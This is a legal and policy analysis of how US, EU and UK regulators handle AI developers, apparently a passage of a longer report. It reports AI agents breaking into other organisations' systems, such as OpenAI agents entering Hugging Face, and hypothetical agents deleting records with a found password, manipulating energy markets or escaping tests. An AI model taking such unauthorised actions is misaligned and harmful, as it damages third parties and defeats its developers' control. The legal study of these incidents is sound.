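OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their own models entered other organisations' systems. According to Smalley's paraphrase of the memorandum, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness.

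A company normally commits a federal crime through a person, usually an employee who acts within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, so prosecutors have to find a human being with a guilty mind. They can use wilful blindness to prove knowledge when someone took care not to know. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the person believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and deliberately avoided learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness meets that test.

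Suppose company A sells an agent that maintains its customers' software. While trying to finish a task, the agent finds a password, uses it to enter a shipping company's servers, and deletes booking records. The shipping company loses $6 million. A's legal position depends on what its staff knew and did beforehand.

| What happened at A | Federal criminal risk | The shipping company's civil suit |
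|---|---|---|
| Nobody had seen the agent use a stray password. Monitoring caught the intrusion in three hours, and A reported it the next day. | Very low, with good evidence that the compliance programme worked | Still possible, with A's own logs as proof of what the agent did |
| Two engineers had reported the same behaviour in tests. A busy manager never read the report. | Low, because this is carelessness, but A would get little credit | Strong evidence of negligence |
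| The manager read the report and told the engineers to stop recording the agent's commands. | Real, because this looks like wilful blindness | Strong, with a chance of punitive damages |

Even the manager who stopped the recording would not be easy to convict. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but it is less clear that it can replace the intent the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If the damage were serious, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

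In September, FBI director Kash Patel went further than the memorandum, suggesting to a congressional hearing that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. That would spare even the manager in the last row. But an answer at a hearing is a weak basis for planning, and Blanche has said the department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

The memorandum gives developers predictability on one point, that an accident alone should not lead to an indictment. That assurance will weaken with each new accident. OpenAI could call its models' behaviour "unprecedented" in July, but a developer whose agent did the same thing in 2027 could not, and a prosecutor would ask what that developer had changed after reading about the earlier cases.

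The department also has not said how much monitoring is enough, how soon a report must arrive to count as timely, or who is responsible for an agent that a customer has reconfigured. Developers have no procedure for asking in advance. Even a developer that followed every suggestion would have no estoppel defence, because no official would have approved its particular conduct. The department has said it may add to the guidance as AI develops.

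Civil juries are a bigger uncertainty. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Reporting promptly to the government might keep A out of criminal court but give the shipping company most of the evidence it needed for a civil suit. That risk would be worth taking for a $6 million loss, but A's lawyers would hesitate if the loss were $6 billion.

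### Where the FDA has promised not to enforce

The December memorandum does not identify any conduct that the government will leave alone, but the FDA does so for some medical software. Software that diagnoses or treats disease is normally a medical device, and many devices need FDA permission before sale. In January 2026 the FDA revised two documents that reduce this burden, *Clinical Decision Support Software* and *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*.

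The first interprets a 2016 statute that excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, not a patient. It must work from medical information such as notes and test results, and cannot analyse scans or raw signals from an instrument. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, without relying mainly on the software.

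In 2022 the FDA read this to cover only software that offers a professional several options. The 2026 version keeps much of that reading, but if only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency intends to use its enforcement discretion to let software recommend that option alone, provided the software meets the other conditions.

Suppose a developer sells hospitals a model that reads a patient's record and suggests treatments. If the model lists three suitable antibiotics with the evidence for each, the developer relies on the statute, which the FDA cannot withdraw. If only one antibiotic would be safe and the model names it, the developer relies on the FDA's promise not to enforce the device requirements. If the model also interprets the patient's chest X-ray, neither protection applies to that function, and the developer must treat it as a device. The condition that clinicians be able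 to independently review the basis for a recommendation is probably the hardest for a language model to meet, because the reasons it gives for an answer may not be what produced the answer.

Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or whether they comply with the device rules if they are. The policy could cover a chatbot that coaches people on sleep and exercise, but not one that tells a diabetic how much insulin to inject. The boundary can move quickly. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. Six months later it revised the policy to cover some non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, as long as the maker sells them for wellness and not to diagnose or manage a disease.

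The FDA's promises are firmer than most because a regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, governs how it uses guidance. Its employees may depart from guidance "only with appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". A company that thinks an official has ignored the procedure can complain to the official's supervisor and then to an ombudsman. The regulation also requires the FDA to seek public comment on important new guidance before using it, unless that is not feasible or appropriate. Under the *Accardi* principle, which requires agencies to follow their own regulations, a court might hold the FDA to its procedure, but it would probably ask only whether a supervisor had agreed.

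The promises also cover more of the total risk than a business review letter would. Congress gave enforcement of the device rules almost entirely to the federal government, so rivals and patients cannot sue a company for selling software without clearance. Patients can still sue under state law if the software injures them, and a company that skips review gives up a possible defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Few AI products go through that review, so most developers would lose little legal protection.

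### A warning from the energy regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity and gas markets, issued its first guidance on AI in trading on November 19, 2026, and offered traders no safe harbor. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), FERC said that using AI is neither a defence to a market manipulation charge nor "a pathway around the scienter element", the requirement to prove a guilty state of mind.

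Suppose an energy company uses A's model to trade. The model finds that losing a little money on physical gas each day moves a price index, which brings a larger profit on contracts tied to the index. Regulators have pursued human traders for the same scheme. FERC would hold the energy company responsible even if no trader had thought of the scheme. FERC's manipulation rule covers reckless as well as deliberate conduct, so the company faces more legal risk than a developer whose agent gains unintended access to someone's computer.

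FERC recommends that companies test AI trading strategies on past market data to look for manipulation, audit the strategies, and consider training their models on earlier enforcement cases to teach them what to avoid. It also recommends keeping the prompts and instructions given to the model, which may count as trading records that some sellers must hold for five years. How people train and monitor the AI will be "critical in determining the intent" behind its trades. A company that followed this advice would have evidence of good faith. Baker Botts warns that a company that ignored it might appear to have a poor compliance programme.

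A company that contests a FERC manipulation penalty can have a federal court decide the case, and the judge would not have to accept FERC's view of how intent works when software places the trade.

The same document covers data centres, so it also affects developers as electricity customers. A developer that takes part in a scheme to reduce consumption during power shortages must cut its use when directed, even during a training run.

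Bank regulators are also issuing guidance for companies that use AI. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 4 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. Banks will probably follow the framework closely, as they do most guidance from their examiners, and ask developers for the evidence examiners want.

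### Export letters that bind

A company can disagree with FDA or FERC guidance and risk losing in court. The Commerce Department's "is informed" letter resembles guidance because an official writes it to one company without any public procedure, but the recipient must obey it.

Export regulations usually work through published lists of products that need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product, and the requirement takes effect with the notice. Under the provision the department cited in June, officials can give notice orally if they follow it with a letter within two working days. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company that has received a letter would struggle to claim it did not know the rule. The bureau has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia, which in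 April 2025 expected one to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the method on an AI model for the first time. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic could not give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence "until further notice". The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

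Lutnick did not explain the decision. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called the response disproportionate. It said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

The legal basis was untested. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the novel claims that the model itself was subject to export law and that letting someone use it was an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the bureau had said that selling computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. That opinion would not have protected a developer that had relied on it by analogy.

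Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the letter. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for court review, so the company could not simply have argued, as the DACA recipients did, that the department had failed to explain its decision. It could have argued that the letter exceeded the department's powers. One of the provisions Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies, but under the statute the government is supposed to identify those technologies through a process that includes public comment.

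Anthropic negotiated instead, and on June 26 Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Legion, a legal technology company, had meanwhile sued the government because its Canadian staff lost access. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than litigation, and the controls were lifted after 18 days, much sooner than most lawsuits end. But Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model beforehand, and that cooperation did not prevent the letter.

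The June letter bound only Anthropic, but other developers had to consider it too. They could learn from it that the department might shut off a model within hours, but not which capability or weakness would lead it to do so.

### Requests before a release

The June 2 executive order, issued ten days before the Anthropic letter, asked developers for a 30-day review before release but disclaimed any licensing requirement. By late June, according to HSF Kramer, the government had not published the procedures or defined which models the order covered.

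On June 26 OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had told officials which partners were taking part, and it called the arrangement a "short-term step". No statute or regulation required OpenAI to agree. But Anthropic had just lost two products, and a developer in OpenAI's position would consider what might happen if it refused.

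Suppose a new model would earn developer A $10 million a day, and officials ask A to limit the release for two weeks, which would halve that income. Agreeing costs $70 million. If A refuses and receives an export letter that shuts the model down for 18 days, it loses $180 million in sales and perhaps another $100 million as customers leave, for a total of $280 million. Agreeing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a letter by more than 25 percentage points. Before June 12, few developers would have put the chance of a letter anywhere near 25 percent. The export power can make a request work like an order even if no official mentions that power.

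In some ways, a government request gives a developer less legal certainty than an order. An order has a stated legal basis and a text that lawyers can interpret, while a request may come in a phone call, with no reasons, no end date and nothing for a judge to review. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech, but a developer relying on the case would have to prove a threat and persuade a court that delaying its model restricted speech.

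Agreeing to a review gives a developer little legal protection. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" might impress a jury if someone sued over harm the model caused. But the Commerce Secretary has no authority to say what the hacking statute, section 5 or state law permits, and the executive order does not make the review a licence.

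Developers could face antitrust liability if they received the same request together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their joint programme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court said that even tacit official approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out its own procedure for approving such plans and the companies had not used it. If an official on a call asked two developers to hold back their models until both were ready, and they agreed with each other to do so, their customers could still sue for triple damages.

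The Commerce Department could remove much of this uncertainty with ordinary guidance. It could publish the test results that would lead it to consider a letter, the time a developer would normally have to fix a weakness first, and the form a request for delay will take. It might not want to be bound by such a list, and it would have to omit details that could help an attacker. But even with a loose policy statement, a developer would know which faults to fix before launch.

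## Guidance in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A policy statement on export letters would leave the Commerce Department largely free to change course, but the European Commission has less freedom. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both EU competition law and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When it publishes guidelines on how it will use those powers, EU courts expect it to follow them or explain why it hasn't.

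### How far EU guidelines bind

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). The Commission had fined a cartel of district heating pipe makers, calculating the fines under guidelines it published after the cartel ended. The companies objected that this was unfair. The Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines and announces that it will apply them. The Commission can still depart from them in a particular case, but only for reasons that respect equal treatment, and a court can annul a decision that lacks such reasons.

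The pipe makers lost anyway, because companies must expect that the Commission may raise fines. The rule stops the Commission from singling out one company, but not from changing its policy for everyone. A company can also claim a "legitimate expectation" of some treatment, but only if officials gave it "precise assurances", according to a ruling reproduced in lexnet.dk's *Nordic Procurement Enforcement*.

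This is still more than an American company gets from the Justice Manual, which its own disclaimer makes almost impossible to enforce in court.

European Commission guidelines bind only the Commission. The French state railway, SNCF, and the travel company Expedia set up a joint venture to sell train tickets online. The French competition authority found the agreement anticompetitive and fined SNCF €5 million and Expedia €500,000, according to Mondaq's *French Supreme Court Confirms the Ability of NCAs to Take Action*. Expedia argued that the companies' market shares were small enough to fall within a Commission notice on minor agreements. The European Court of Justice (2012) ruled that a national authority can act below the notice's thresholds if the agreement appreciably restricts competition. Only the Commission has to follow the notice, as JD Supra explains.

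Schenker (2013) concerned Austrian freight companies that had agreed on tariffs for years. An Austrian court had classed the arrangement as a minor cartel under national law, and a law firm had advised that it was lawful. The Court of Justice held that neither fact protected the companies from a fine. A lawyer's advice cannot create a legitimate expectation, and neither can a national authority's approval, because national authorities have no power to declare that conduct complies with EU competition law. The result resembles the American rule that a state official's approval is no defence to a federal charge.

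### What signing the Code of Practice proves

National authorities matter less under the AI Act than in antitrust, because only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets those duties. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote that it "will base its enforcement action" on them, and a similar announcement limited its discretion in *Dansk Rørindustri*.

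The guidelines cover who has duties under the Act, and the separate *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and a board of member states then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk and commits signatories to assess dangers such as loss of control, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and report serious incidents.

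A developer can sign or show compliance in some other way.

| Route | What it proves | What the developer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the Code and carry it out | Helps to show compliance, but is not conclusive | The Commission mainly checks whether the developer keeps to the Code, and may reduce a fine |
| Use other measures | Depends on whether the developer can show that they are enough, for example by comparing them with the Code | More requests for information and for access to models |
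| Follow an official EU technical standard, once one exists | The Act presumes compliance | The Commission would have to rebut the presumption |

Signing therefore gives less protection than a safe harbour. If A signed and followed the whole Code, the Commission could in theory still find that A had broken the Act. It would have trouble defending that finding, because it had judged the Code adequate. It could more easily argue that A had implemented the Code badly.

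A developer can sign only some chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but it loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it leaves out. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Code offers little protection against private claims. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to EU laws other than the AI Act, "including on liability". New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026, and in some cases require courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement. If an injured user argued that a breach of the AI Act triggered that presumption, a national judge would decide and would not have to follow the Commission.

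### The first-year promise

Developers' duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers until a year later. The Code appeared three weeks before the duties began, and some of its security measures take months to build. The Commission therefore promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act".

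That promise mattered even in a year without fines, because the Commission could later have fined a developer for its conduct during that year. Suppose A signed in July 2025, finished its security work in May 2026, and in 2027 faced a fine for the months before the work was finished. A would argue that the Commission had given it a precise written assurance. The Commission might reply that the AI Office promised in the *General FAQ* only that it "will not necessarily consider" such signatories to have broken their commitments. A would probably still win, because it relied on a public statement addressed to a small group of companies, and because the guidelines also refer to fining providers that are "not fully compliant" on August 2, 2026. A developer that never signed would have a much weaker case.

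The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act began on schedule on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The EU amended the Act's timetable only for other duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

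The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with the AI Office, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". This is first-hand evidence that the Commission kept its word. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model yet.

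### Does stealing a model count as a "serious incident"?

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an "AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Suppose hackers copy the underlying files of B's newest model, and B finds no sign that anyone has used them. The theft has not clearly caused any of these harms, and B's model is not an AI system in the Act's sense until someone builds it into a product.

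The Commission nevertheless wrote in its guidelines that the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model is stolen or escapes. Under the Code, B would have to report within five days of learning of the breach.

Both sides have good arguments. The Act applies the term "serious incident" to models, but its definition mentions only systems, so a court has to adapt the definition somehow. A stolen model could help someone attack a hospital next month, and a report after the attack would come too late. In B's favour, the definition is a closed list of harms that have already happened. Article 55 puts incident reporting and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*), which suggests that lawmakers did not see a security failure as an incident in itself. Recital 115, in the European Commission's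 official text, also treats the two duties separately. And courts are reluctant to punish conduct that the law does not clearly cover.

The Code (Samwald et al.) does not settle the matter even for companies that signed it. It sets a five-day deadline for breaches, but provides that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. It also calls for signatories to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, which supports the opposite reading.

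If B stayed silent and the Commission fined it, B could challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the judges preferred the narrow definition, they would cancel the fine, because guidelines cannot create a duty that the Act does not contain. If B had signed the Code, it would still have broken its promise and could lose the lighter supervision signatories enjoy. If the judges agreed with the Commission, B could not escape the fine by showing that its lawyers had read the Act differently. The Act punishes intentional or negligent breaches, the same words the Court applied in *Schenker*, and B would struggle to claim it had not seen the guidelines.

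B will therefore probably report, even if it thinks the Commission is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Commission has a 50 percent chance of learning about an unreported theft and would then impose a €60 million fine. If B thinks the fine has a 40 percent chance of surviving in court, not reporting would cost it €12 million on average. If reporting costs €3 million in staff time and follow-up questions, B saves an average of €9 million by doing so. The Commission's reading may never be tested in court, because even companies with a reason to challenge it have a stronger reason to comply.

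If a court later adopted the narrow reading, B would have reported something it had no duty to report. Under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission must keep business secrets confidential. But the AI Office could still use the report to ask whether B's security was adequate, and an American plaintiff could ask for B's own copy.

The opposite mistake would be less dangerous to a company that had followed the guidelines. If the Commission had told developers not to report a certain kind of event, and a court later ruled that the Act required them to, the Commission could hardly fine them for not having reported it.

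Attacks by models in 2026 raised similar questions. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before the public knew. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to file its report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". The article also notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

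Accidents during testing raise a further difficulty, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission avoids much of the problem by treating a model as the same model from the start of its main training run onward, and the recital on incidents mentions a model's "development" as well as its use. But if an agent escaped from a test and its developer then abandoned the model, it would be hard to say which released model the incident concerned.

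The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, does not cover general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for more information. It also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The companies' answers may lead to the first case that tests the Commission's reading of the Act.

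### Informal antitrust guidance from Brussels

The Commission also has a procedure somewhat like the American business review letter. Under a notice it revised in 2022, companies can ask for a guidance letter on how EU competition law applies to a plan. The question must be new or unresolved, and an answer must be useful beyond the companies that asked, for example because the plan matters to the EU economy. The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions. It published its first letters under the revised notice in July 2025. One concerned port operators that wanted to buy electric cargo equipment together, and another carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group.

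A and B's joint test would probably meet these conditions, since no EU court has ruled on rivals testing each other's unreleased models. The Commission could still re-examine the test after issuing a favourable letter, but would have to take its earlier view into account. Under *Expedia*, the German or French authority could still investigate, and customers could still sue in national courts.

EU law also allows the Commission to decide formally that an agreement does not infringe the competition rules. National authorities and courts could not contradict that decision. No American agency can give A and B comparable protection under the Sherman Act. But companies have no right to ask for a Commission decision of this kind, and the Commission seems never to have made one.

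### The British open door

Companies that want to cooperate for an environmental purpose can get a firmer promise in the United Kingdom. In October 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors. Under its open-door policy, companies, trade associations and charities can bring a plan to the CMA for informal advice. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies address those it raises, it undertakes not to fine them for carrying out the plan, even if it later decides that the plan broke the law. The promise does not apply if they withheld relevant information.

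The CMA gave its first published advice to the Fairtrade Foundation in November 2023. The charity wanted supermarkets to jointly commit to buying more Fairtrade products, such as bananas and coffee, on long-term contracts. The CMA thought the plan was unlikely to cause competition concerns. It published its reasoning so that other organisations could see what it was likely to accept.

The CMA could extend this model to AI safety by issuing new guidance, without asking Parliament. A and B could then discuss their test with officials while designing it and change anything that worried the officials. They would also know that if the CMA later changed its mind, it could stop future tests but would not fine them for past ones. An American business review letter contains no such promise about civil cases, although the Antitrust Division cannot collect civil fines.

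The guidance also treats climate change agreements in a way that would matter for an agreement to slow development. UK law exempts a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. "Consumers" normally means the people who buy the product, but for climate change agreements the CMA counts the benefits to everyone in the country, because everyone gains from lower emissions.

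Suppose developers A and B agree to delay a model for three months to fix a danger, and the delay costs its British users £40 million. If the lower risk of an accident is worth £15 million to those users and £60 million to the whole population, the agreement would fail the ordinary test but pass the one the CMA uses for climate agreements. Since *Professional Engineers*, American courts have refused to weigh public safety against lost competition.

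The benefits of an AI safety agreement are harder to measure than those of a climate agreement. Engineers can estimate how many tonnes of carbon a climate agreement will save, and the British government publishes values for a tonne. Nobody has a comparable figure for a slightly smaller chance of an AI accident, so the CMA would have to rely heavily on estimates from companies that might profit from the delay. It could ask the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, for a second opinion. This would partly answer the objection that competition officials are poor judges of AI risk, but the estimate would still be very uncertain. The CMA would do better to start with agreements on joint tests and sharing threat data, which would not require such an estimate.

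The British promise would protect A and B only from action by the CMA. Customers could still claim damages in British courts, and the companies would need separate answers from the US and EU authorities about the same test. Each answer would depend on what the companies had disclosed, so they would have to give all three authorities the same account of the plan and any changes to it.
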